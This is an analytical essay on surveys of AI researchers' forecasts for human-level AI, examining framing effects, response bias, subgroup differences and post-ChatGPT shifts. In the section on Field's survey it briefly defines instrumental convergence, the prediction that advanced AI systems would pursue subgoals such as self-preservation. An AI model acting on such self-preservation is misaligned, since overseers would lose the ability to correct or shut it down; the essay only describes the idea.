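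| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |

Respondents who had first considered particular occupations gave a probability of HLMI within twenty years that was a thousand times lower than the others gave. Among respondents who answered in years, the wait for an even chance slightly more than doubled. (The published paper on the 2016 survey has 100 years where Grace has 90.) The thousandfold drop sounds far worse than the doubling, mostly because small probabilities can change by enormous factors while moving only a few percentage points. The drop still matters to anyone planning for the next twenty years, because a 10% chance of HLMI in that time would justify far more preparation than a chance of one in ten thousand.

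Before respondents date FAOL, they name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues report that the most common answers in 2023 were in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77). Many respondents had therefore just been thinking about how hard it would be to automate work like their own when they dated FAOL.

Zaller and Feldman's account fits this well. Suppose a researcher knows some things that suggest HLMI in about 20 years, such as the pace of recent results, and others that suggest 100, such as how clumsy robots are. If the two kinds come to mind equally often, the researcher's answers will average 60 years. If an earlier question about surgeons raises the share of thoughts that suggest 100 years to four in five, the average becomes 84. The researcher answers honestly and knows the same things both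 times. On this account, the researcher has no settled estimate that a better question would have revealed.

It is hard to believe that respondents thought disruption likely enough to explain the whole difference between their HLMI and FAOL answers. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so someone with firm views who expects wars or bans could consistently give a later date for FAOL. The FAOL curve reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. If it rose evenly in between, it stood at about 15% in 2047, when the HLMI curve stood at 50%. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to see about a 70% chance of a disruption before 2047 that prevents full automation, or 60% if the FAOL curve had already reached 20% by then.

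Respondents may also have understood "task" narrowly, as a benchmark problem with a clear beginning and end. A job also includes deciding which task comes next, dealing with customers and noticing when the instructions make no sense. "Every task" covers these too, but a respondent who spends a minute on the question may not think of them. Or the word "occupation" may make people think about unions, licences and lost wages, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, considers a version of this, in which respondents expect humans to keep AI out of at least one job, and would like the team to ask clarifying questions. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

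Mowshowitz thinks the two dates together make no sense. He proposes to treat 2047 as what the researchers think, because they are probably thinking more clearly about that question, and to use 2116 only for comparison with other answers to similar wording. He also finds 2047 the more reasonable forecast, if a little late, which may influence his view of which question they thought about more clearly. Someone with longer timelines could argue just as easily that respondents think better after considering actual jobs than when asked about "every task" without doing so first. Neither argument establishes which date, if either, the researchers believed before the survey began.

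### Years or probabilities

The other large framing effect comes from the answer format. In 2016, respondents who supplied years gave a median of 40 years for an even chance of HLMI. Those who supplied probabilities gave a median of 30% for HLMI within 40 years. The two groups differed less on when the chance would reach 10%, which one put at 15 years and the other at 20.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found the effect in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. Grace adds that it also appeared in most of the questions the team had tried on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The effect is therefore not peculiar to AI researchers. Psychologists who study forecasting had already documented it, but their work gave no clear guidance on which format produces better predictions, so the team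 averaged the two.

Averaging makes sense when two measurements err in opposite directions from the same true value. If there is no true value, the average depends partly on how the survey team divides its sample. In 2023 the team chose to split respondents evenly, so 875 people gave years for HLMI and 837 gave probabilities. If three quarters of the sample had been asked for years, the same views would have produced a headline date earlier than 2047. The team averages the two answer formats into one date but reports HLMI and FAOL separately, although it suspects that the gap between them is also a framing effect.

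Misunderstanding may explain part of the format effect. The chance that something has happened by a given date cannot shrink as the date moves later, yet in 2023 the team discarded 555 answers, from 206 people, in which it did. They discarded 117 more because the three probabilities added up to 100 and the same person had given shrinking probabilities elsewhere. Some of these people had probably divided 100% among successive periods. Someone who does this and enters 20%, 30% and 50% believes there is a 50% chance of the event by the end of the second period, but an analyst will record 30%. If that person never gave a shrinking series, the answer stays in the data and makes the group's forecast look later than it is, which is the direction of the observed effect. However, shrinking answers were only about 3% of the 17,793 that the team checked, so such misreading would have to be much more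 common than the visible cases suggest to explain a difference of 17 years.

### How much thought respondents had given the subject

ESPAI includes a question that bears directly on non-attitudes. It asks how much thought respondents have given in the past to when HLMI or something similar will be developed. In 2023, 7.6% answered "a great deal". The paper on the 2016 survey gives all the answers:

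| Prior thought about when HLMI will come, 2016 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very little | 6% |
| A little | 27% |
| A moderate amount | 28% |
| A lot | 31% |
| A great deal | 8% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains what the options mean in a companion question about the social impacts of AI: "a little" means the subject has come up in conversation a few times; "a moderate amount" means reading something about it now and again; and "a lot" means having thought enough to have one's own views. If respondents understood the timing question in the same way, about three in five in 2016 did not claim views of their own on when HLMI would arrive. Yet earlier in the same survey, the team had asked them for points on a probability curve spanning decades.

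This is the best evidence that many respondents formed their answers only when asked. Those answers can still have some value as forecasts, because researchers who have never thought about HLMI dates still know how their experiments have been going. The lack of prior thought is a bigger problem for treating the answers as the field's opinion, since respondents would have to have held those beliefs before they were asked.

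Grace and colleagues cite the 7.6% as evidence that people with an ideological interest in AI's future did not dominate the sample. The figure does support that, but it also means that few respondents had thought hard about the question. The survey team therefore can't easily claim both that the sample had few enthusiasts and that its answers were well considered.

Converse's work suggests a further test. If framing effects come from a lack of settled belief, they should be smaller among respondents who had thought about the subject a lot. The 2023 answers are public in anonymised form, so anyone can check this. The group that had thought about it most would be too small for the test, since 7.6% of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question is about 130, or 65 for each answer format. Adding those who answered "a lot" would give a large enough sample if the proportions were similar to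 those of 2016. If the two formats still produced answers that differed by a factor of two in this combined group, lack of thought would be a poor explanation for the framing effect.

### The one-in-X experiment

An experiment on the risk of human extinction raises the same doubt more strongly. Grace and colleagues report that Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in different ways and got estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart. A fall of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million. The respondents who gave the low estimates first read examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". Because they got the examples and the format together, the comparison does not show which mattered more.

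ESPAI respondents give a median of 5% or 10% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, depending on the wording. Respondents who think in whole percentages and have no feeling for small risks might say 5% when they mean something minute. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%. It would be odd if these answers stood for tiny numbers too, or if they were sincere but hardly anyone sincerely meant 5%. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the answers from the lightning version are not necessarily more reliable.

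She also argues that people who think about AI risk for longer will come across other examples of improbable events, so their estimates should fall if the effect is general. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought more gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This is weaker support than it seems because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, one reason people think about a risk is that they worry about it.

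Grace's reply works well against the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and write it down wrongly, but less well against Zaller and Feldman's account, in which respondents may have no number in mind until they are asked. A respondent who has just read about lightning compares extinction with lightning. Without that example, the same person compares it with whatever else seems unlikely, and 5% is a natural way to write "unlikely but possible". Both answers would be sincere. A smaller discrepancy within ESPAI also supports their account. The median was 5% for extinction caused by AI in general and 10% for extinction caused by a failure to control AI, which is only one way AI could cause it. Mowshowitz wonders whether this is the conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. He also shows that the medians exaggerate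 the difference. Hardly anyone answers 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who answer 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%.

This problem affects estimates of when HLMI will arrive less than estimates of extinction risk. Most of the probabilities involved are far above one in a million, and nobody enters 50% to mean "negligible". The exception is the near future, where the 2016 respondents gave either 10% or 0.01% for the same twenty years.

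### What the survey team can repair

AI Impacts tests its survey questions by having people explain aloud, as they answer, what they think each question means and how they are reaching an answer. For the 2023 survey, the team tested new questions this way on AI researchers and students. The method is good at catching misreadings. If a respondent says "so these three should add up to 100", the team can rewrite the instruction. It might also show whether people who hear "every task" are picturing benchmark problems. But it can't help when respondents understand a question and have no existing belief about the answer, as with someone who says "I've never thought about this, let's say thirty years".

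The team is also limited in how much it can fix after the first round. Most of the questions date from 2016, and improving one makes its answers harder to compare with earlier ones. For example, respondents who supply probabilities estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, although the last horizon for other milestones is 50 years. This discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team has kept it for consistency.

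Randomly assigning wordings to respondents measures the framing effect and prevents any one wording from determining the headline result unnoticed, but it cannot show which wording comes closest to what respondents believe. An average over several wordings also doesn't represent all the ways of asking. The team tried two answer formats, and adding a "1-in-X" version would have changed the average again.

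Zaller and Feldman dismissed keeping the question order constant from one survey to the next, or randomising it, as a "patch-up" that only stops the problem from becoming conspicuous. This criticism is less fair to ESPAI than to most polls, because Grace and colleagues publish the size of their framing effects and treat them as a reason to doubt the accuracy of their forecasts. It does apply to anyone who quotes the 2047 date without the 2116 date.

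### What holds up when the wording matters

In 2023, respondents gave at least a 10% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2037, and at least a 50% chance by 2116, whether the team asked about tasks or jobs. The 10% dates, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for jobs, were only ten years apart. So the survey is much stronger evidence that researchers took the possibility of early arrival seriously than it is for any particular 50% date.

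A comparison between two rounds with the same wording is also safer than a single date. Let B(t) be the waiting time that the field's knowledge and mood would support in year t, and let f be the factor by which a particular wording stretches or shrinks it. The survey reports

R(t) = f(t) × B(t)

and nobody knows f. But if f is the same in both rounds, it cancels when one result is divided by the other, and the proportional change in R is the change in B. A bathroom scale that always reads 10% too high still shows correctly that someone has lost a tenth of their weight. This is why Mowshowitz can dismiss 2116 as a date and still find it useful for comparison. Grace and colleagues made such a comparison for the change from 2022 to 2023. They looked only at respondents who supplied years, set aside the most extreme answers, and found that the wait for HLMI had still shortened by about 12 years.

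This depends on whether f stays constant. Comparing the two milestones provides a partial check, because the ratio of their waiting times should stay the same if the framing effects do.

| Survey | Years to even odds of HLMI | Years to even odds of FAOL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |

Between 2022 and 2023, both waiting times fell by a little over a third, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The gap shrank from 104 years to 69, so the framing effect seems to behave more like a multiplier than a fixed number of years. This pattern does not hold between 2016 and 2022, when the wait for HLMI became shorter and the wait for FAOL became longer. A reader who followed only one question would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Small samples may explain the difference, since only 97 people answered the FAOL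 question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

A constant ratio is reassuring, but both factors could still have changed together. Zaller and Feldman's account gives a reason to expect this, because recent events influence which considerations come to mind. After a year full of AI news, respondents may think first of impressive demonstrations whatever the wording, and both dates would then move earlier by a similar proportion even if few people had revised a settled view.

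## Whose opinion the surveys record

A survey team measures only the opinions of the people who answer its questions, however well it words them. There is no membership list of AI researchers, so the team has to decide who counts as one and then persuade enough of them to reply. Either step can change the resulting date by years.

### Where the field ends

For ESPAI, the field consists of people who published at certain venues in the previous year. In 2022, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because it was sharing the email addresses with another survey. In 2023, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

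The advantage of this rule is that outsiders can check it, since the team doesn't pick the people it considers expert. But the rule gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it leaves out anyone who published nothing at those venues that year. A company researcher whose work is secret may know more than most authors about what next year's models will do and still not be invited.

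Müller and Bostrom combined four groups, which differed in how willing they were to answer and in what they expected. Müller and Bostrom report these figures:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
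| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All four groups | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

Three of the four groups gave a median between 2048 and 2050, but the median for all respondents was 2040. The fourth group, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, was committed to returning AI research to that goal. Its members were also the most likely to answer, partly because Müller and Bostrom had hosted the conferences. They were a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the respondents. A poll of only the most-cited authors would have given a median ten years later than the pooled one.

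The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the scientific society that runs the AAAI conference, included a poll in its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question was about a method, so the result does not show how long researchers expect to wait, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they expect a long wait. Someone who expects a new approach to succeed by 2035 could give the same answer as someone who expects no such system this century.

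Company staff are a much narrower population. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with adults in the United States. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve.

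The staff may expect more from AI because they have seen it do more in their own work. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the US adults said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The staff may also have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress. Either way, the 91% figure measures opinion at one company, and "staff" is a broader category than "researchers". ESPAI has no question about Nobel-level discoveries, so nobody can say how far the staff differ from conference authors on this point.

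Whom a survey should cover depends on what the reader wants to know. A poll of authors from six publication venues gives little information about what the builders of the largest models expect, because most of those authors work elsewhere. Surveying the builders' staff would address that question, but it would show little about whether researchers with no stake in the companies share those expectations.

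### Who answered in 2023

The ESPAI team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of those addresses failed. That left 18,459 people who could have received the invitation, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues consider this response rate typical for a large expert survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

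A low response rate is less informative than it seems. If r is the response rate, the error that non-response adds to an average is

bias = (1 − r) × (average of respondents − average of non-respondents)

With a 15% response rate, the survey's bias is 85% of the difference in views between respondents and non-respondents. Doubling the response rate would reduce the bias only to 70% of that difference, if the difference stayed the same. If the two groups hold the same views, there is no bias at any response rate. The bias therefore depends mainly on whether people's opinions affect their decision to take part.

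Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round but a response rate of only 4%. If the respondents' average probability of some event was ten points higher than the non-respondents' in both surveys, the error would be 9.6 points in the larger survey and 8.5 points in ESPAI, a small difference. The extra respondents would also add little precision. If individual answers typically vary by 30 points, going from 2,778 people to about 4,250 reduces the random error of the average from roughly 0.6 points to 0.5.

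Grace's other criticisms of that survey are more serious than the one about its response rate. As far as she can tell, the survey reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. Outsiders cannot reconstruct how its population was chosen, and it apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. Grace is comparing the survey with her own, so her assessment isn't neutral, but these are the right problems to look for.

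The ESPAI team tries to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they take the survey. Its invitation gives the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk, because doing so could attract people who worry about AI and put off people who dislike such worries. But the invitation includes the names and affiliations of some team members and links to earlier rounds, so it doesn't hide the subject of risk completely.

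The team also offers payment. In a pilot, it offered one group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and another group nothing. The group offered money was much more likely to respond, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Enthusiasts would probably have filled in the questionnaire for free. The money is meant to attract people who aren't interested enough in the subject to spend 16 minutes on it, the team's estimate of the median time. Repeated reminders do something similar for people who are busy. Payment may introduce a smaller bias of its own, since $50 means more to a student than to a senior professor.

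To see who was missing, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was that people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate (the rate for everyone invited), and people in Asia at 84% of it. The *FAQ* describes two of these figures slightly differently, comparing women with the base rate and applying the 84% to people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia.

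These gaps look large, but they matter only if the missing people would have given different dates. Women were about one in ten of both groups, and the difference that the team found in their answers was that they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Citation count had no significant effect on HLMI dates. Region of study did, and here it is possible to estimate the error. Of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave their region, about 39% had studied in Asia, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they took part at 84% of the base rate, their proper share is

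39% / 0.84 ≈ 46%

and correcting it would move the average by

(0.46 − 0.39) × 11 years ≈ 0.8 years

The shortage of Asian-educated respondents appears to have made the 2047 date less than a year too late. This estimate is only approximate because the survey averages probability curves, not dates.

The shortage of industry researchers is harder to correct for. If, for illustration, a fifth of the respondents worked in industry, then about a third of the non-respondents did, and about 31% of everyone invited. If industry researchers also expected HLMI ten years earlier than the rest, correcting for the shortage would make the HLMI date about one year earlier. Grace and colleagues found no significant association between most of these characteristics and HLMI dates, so the true correction may be smaller.

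The comparison shows that respondents resemble the field in the characteristics the team could find online, but it can't show whether their opinions are typical, because the non-respondents never gave theirs.

### Self-selection by opinion

Critics of ESPAI worry that people who already think about advanced AI are more likely to take part. Müller and Bostrom had the same concern about their own poll, since people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea might have declined to answer, some of them on principle. They selected 28 non-respondents from two of their groups and urged them by personal email to respond, but only three did. The two from the group of most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than that group did, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their concern, but three answers are too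 few to provide much.

Grace's reply in the *FAQ* is mostly about a different accusation, that worried researchers have inflated the survey's estimates of extinction risk. Her best evidence is that people who had thought very little or only a little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This result doesn't carry over to timelines, because people who aren't worried about AI could still expect unusually fast progress. Also, so many people answer exactly 5% that removing a group of respondents may leave the median risk unchanged, whereas the HLMI date comes from averaged curves and moves whenever the mix of respondents changes. The corresponding test for timelines would be to calculate an HLMI date for the people who had thought least about the subject, which anyone could do with the public data.

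The vague invitation also does less to prevent self-selection on timelines than on risk. Recipients learn from it that the survey is about the future of AI progress, the subject of the timeline questions, but not that it will mention extinction. A researcher who thinks forecasting AI is a waste of time can therefore decline without opening the survey.

Other parts of Grace's reply apply equally to both subjects. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of those who did answer reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often was about timelines (how many years it would take before AI researchers could be automated), but 90% still answered it. So once people had opened the survey, their opinions could have had little effect on who was counted, but about 15,200 people with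 working addresses never opened it.

Grace also doubts that many people take part because they recognise the organisers. In 2022 she tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and no logo. All the combinations had response rates of 8–9% before further reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

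Her argument about numbers is the most useful one for timelines. People with a strong interest in the future of AI are probably overrepresented, but there are not many of them, if the 7.6% who had thought "a great deal" about HLMI's timing are any guide. Suppose the share was the same among those who dated HLMI, and make the extreme assumption that every one of them was certain it would arrive by 2047. The average for all respondents was 50%, so the average for the rest would be

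(50 − 7.6) / 0.924 ≈ 46%

The curve rises by about two percentage points a year, so excluding all the most interested respondents would make the estimated date only about two years later.

This does not rule out milder selection across the whole field. Suppose half of the field gives a 70% chance of HLMI by 2047 and the other half gives 30%, so the true average is 50%. If 20% of the first half and 10% of the second respond, the overall response rate is 15%, as it was in 2023. The respondents' average is then about 57%, and the survey's date is roughly three years too early. An error of ten years or more would require opinion to affect participation much more strongly, or the two halves to disagree more.

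Grace suggests testing for self-selection by offering some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the people who answered only for the larger payment gave later dates than those who answered for $50, the people who still refused would probably give later dates too. If the dates were the same, self-selection would be much less of a concern.

### How opinion varies with position

Even a survey with no non-response bias would combine groups with very different expectations. In 2016, according to Grace, the aggregate forecast was that HLMI was 30 years away among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. If those figures held for everyone educated in each region, a survey population that was 60% Asian-educated and 40% North American-educated would give an average about 18 years earlier than one that was 20% Asian-educated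 and 80% North American-educated, even if both surveys were conducted correctly.

The regional difference appeared again in 2022 and 2023. The 11-year gap in 2023 is between people who studied in Asia and everyone else combined, so comparing it with the 44-year gap in 2016 doesn't show that the difference has shrunk by three quarters. The groups are also based on where people took their first degree, and many researchers who studied in Beijing or Delhi have since spent their careers in California. The survey does not show whether they already held their expectations when they moved, or whether people with short timelines are more likely to emigrate.

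*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that interviewees who knew Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism there about intelligence explosions, in which AI systems design ever better successors. One professor from China described Chinese companies as focused on applications and on making money. Such scepticism is compatible with the regional pattern, because a researcher can expect machines to match people at every task within 25 years and also think that no explosion will follow. The interviews also record only a few people's impressions of what others think.

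The same 25 interviews, held in August and September 2025, showed a clearer division between academics and researchers at frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models. The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that could automate AI research. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles. One doctoral student argued that language models would not come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Some academics disagreed with their colleagues, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

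The participants themselves offered several explanations:

- Researchers at the labs had seen progress at first hand and remembered earlier objections that had turned out to be wrong.
- Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism. One professor said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", and a doctoral student said that raising such scenarios risked ridicule.
- Strong believers leave academia to join the labs.
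- Labs depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate.

The first explanation suggests that a forecaster should give more weight to the lab researchers, and the last suggests the opposite. The explanations matter less to someone who only wants to record opinion, but if the second is right and academics avoid the subject because it could harm their reputation, an anonymous survey may record different views from those they express at work.

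The interviews are good evidence that such reasons exist but weak evidence of how common they are, because Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random. They found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations. Only seven participants worked at frontier labs and nine in academia. Claude sorted the participants' positions into the categories that Field and colleagues used for their comparisons.

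A survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at a different division. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded, for a total of 111. The survey asked when people thought artificial general intelligence should be built, not when they expected it, but some of its statements bear on timelines. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5:

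| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI, gave very different answers from everyone else, but the comparison depends on very few of them. Every average that Field reports for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme under which Field ran the survey.

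Opinion also varied with knowledge of ideas from safety research. One of these is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it is equally possible that people who already take the risks seriously choose to read about them. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in most cases an argument about the dangers of advanced technology, and their views changed little. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, though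 a single short passage is a weak test of it.

Field's results and the interviews seem to conflict on industry researchers' views. In the interviews, company researchers were the most confident that current progress would continue. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly less likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence. In ESPAI, academics and industry researchers gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%. The interviews probably differ from the surveys because "industry" covers anyone with a job at a company, including people who build recommendation systems for shops, while the interviews concerned staff at five frontier companies. A survey that reports only "academia" and "industry" could miss the division found in the interviews, because it would group the small number of frontier-lab researchers with everyone else in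 industry.

### One date or several

The 2047 date can represent the field as an election result represents a country, because it combines the respondents' answers with equal weight. That is enough for many purposes, such as showing that early dates are not confined to a few enthusiasts. But a reader can't learn from it what a typical researcher believes when answers vary with education or employer.

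Publishing separate dates for subgroups would let readers apply their own weights. A reader who thinks Asian-educated researchers should count in proportion to their share of the invitations can make the correction above only because Grace and colleagues published the regional figures. Separate dates would also show which conclusions depend on the choice of population. It would matter little which group a policymaker consulted if frontier-lab authors and academic authors gave HLMI dates five years apart, but if the gap were thirty years, readers of any survey would first need to know how many of each had answered.

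The survey team assigns question formats at random, so each large subgroup receives roughly the same mixture. A reader can therefore have more confidence in the order of two large subgroups' dates than in either date alone. In the 2023 survey, the choice of format moved the date by 17 years, more than the 11 years that separated Asian-educated respondents from the rest, but it affected both groups.

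Results for small subgroups would often be misleading. ESPAI's paper reports that time in the field and citation count had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but it divides the respondents for whom it has these details into quarters of 36 to 65 people. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the difference between two groups of 50 has a margin of error of about 12 points, or some six years on the HLMI curve. Junior and senior researchers could therefore differ by five years without the survey detecting it. The regional groups are far more reliable, with 624 respondents who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America. Dividing the sample in many ways also produces some differences by chance, so the team would need to choose its subgroups before seeing the answers, which it could do in its preregistered analysis plan.

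Even a survey with large subgroups would not show why researchers' opinions vary with their positions. A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could help, because some researchers move from universities to frontier labs while it is running. If they predicted earlier dates than their colleagues before they moved, the labs are attracting people who expect rapid progress. If their predictions shift earlier only after they move, and by more than their former colleagues' do, something about working at a lab is changing their minds.

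## What changes between surveys show, and the case of ChatGPT

ESPAI does not follow individual researchers, but AI Impacts has asked the field nearly the same questions four times, so the answers show how its expectations have changed. The 50% date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but by October 2023 it was thirteen years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys give some support to the idea that ChatGPT caused the change, but they can't separate its effect from that of everything else that happened in the fourteen months between them.

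### The series from 2016 to 2024

Grace and colleagues give these dates for the three rounds:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(Their text has 2136 for the 2016 FAOL date, where their table has 2138.)

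Before ChatGPT, expectations were moving later, if they were moving at all. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI barely changed, but the 10% date moved four years later and the FAOL date moved about 25 years later. The dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016 also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 timeline surveys up to 2022. Most of their aggregate dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but in surveys since 2016 most fell between 2040 and 2070.

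Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, most forecast dates moved earlier. The FAOL date came forward by 48 years, and the dates for all four named occupations also came forward. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

The 13-year shift in the HLMI date and the 48-year shift in the FAOL date reflect about the same change of opinion. If each 2022 curve rose evenly between its 10% and 50% dates, the HLMI curve was at about 33% in 2047 and the FAOL curve at about 33% in 2116. In the 2023 survey, both curves were at 50% in those years. The average respondent had become about 17 percentage points more confident on both questions, and the FAOL date moved further because its curve is flatter.

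The series of headline dates stops there for now, since AI Impacts' overview of the 2024 round gives no HLMI year. The two rounds can be roughly compared on one narrower milestone, an AI solution to a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023, respondents put this 27 years away, or about 2050, according to the Grace and colleagues preprint. Todd gives a date of about 2054 from the 2024 round. If the two figures are comparable, researchers' expectations for mathematics moved slightly later during a period when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is weak evidence that the shift of 2023 had stopped, because it concerns one task out of dozens and the answers may have been combined differently in each round.

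### Calendar dates and waiting times

ESPAI's analysts convert waiting times into calendar dates, so an unchanged opinion can look like a change, depending on which number a reader follows.

A researcher who answers "forty years" in both 2016 and 2022 has moved her predicted date for HLMI from 2056 to 2062. If another researcher predicts 2060 both times, his wait shrinks from 44 years to 38, but only he has kept the same belief about when HLMI will come. The field's answers as a whole changed like his, since the average wait fell from 45 years to 38 while the predicted date barely changed.

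The distinction matters little for HLMI between 2022 and 2023, because the wait fell by 14 years and the passage of time accounts for only a little over one of them. AI Impacts could reasonably say that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades without specifying which measure it meant.

The time that passes between surveys matters a great deal for nearer milestones. If the average task moved one calendar year earlier in fourteen months, the expected wait for it shortened by about 2.2 years, more than half of which was simply time passing. A task that respondents in 2022 expected in ten years would then be 7.8 years away in 2023, a reduction of 22%. The expected wait for HLMI fell by 37%, a larger proportional drop, which is odd if researchers base their HLMI dates on their views about individual tasks.

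### Chance, venues and newcomers

The 2022 and 2023 samples consisted of different people, so the average forecast could have moved for reasons unrelated to AI. One has to check whether researchers changed their minds before asking which event caused the change.

Sampling error is the easiest explanation to exclude. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to compare the respondents who gave years in the two rounds, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the wait for HLMI was 7.6 to 17.4 years. A little over a year of that reduction is the time that passed between the surveys, but even the low end of the interval leaves a shift of more than six years in the predicted date. For FAOL, the wait fell by 37.5 years, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62.

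The answer format can't explain the shift either. Even with the format that produces later dates, the 2023 estimate was 34 years until HLMI, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

The four venues added in 2023 are a more serious rival. An illustrative example shows how much they could matter. Suppose that authors from the original venues expect HLMI in 2050 on average, that authors from the new venues expect it in 2040, and that neither group ever changes its mind. A survey of the original venues gives 2050. If authors from the new venues then become 60% of the sample, the next survey gives

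0.4 × 2050 + 0.6 × 2040 = 2044

The forecast date has moved six years earlier even though nobody changed their mind, and a journalist could easily attribute the change to a product released that year.

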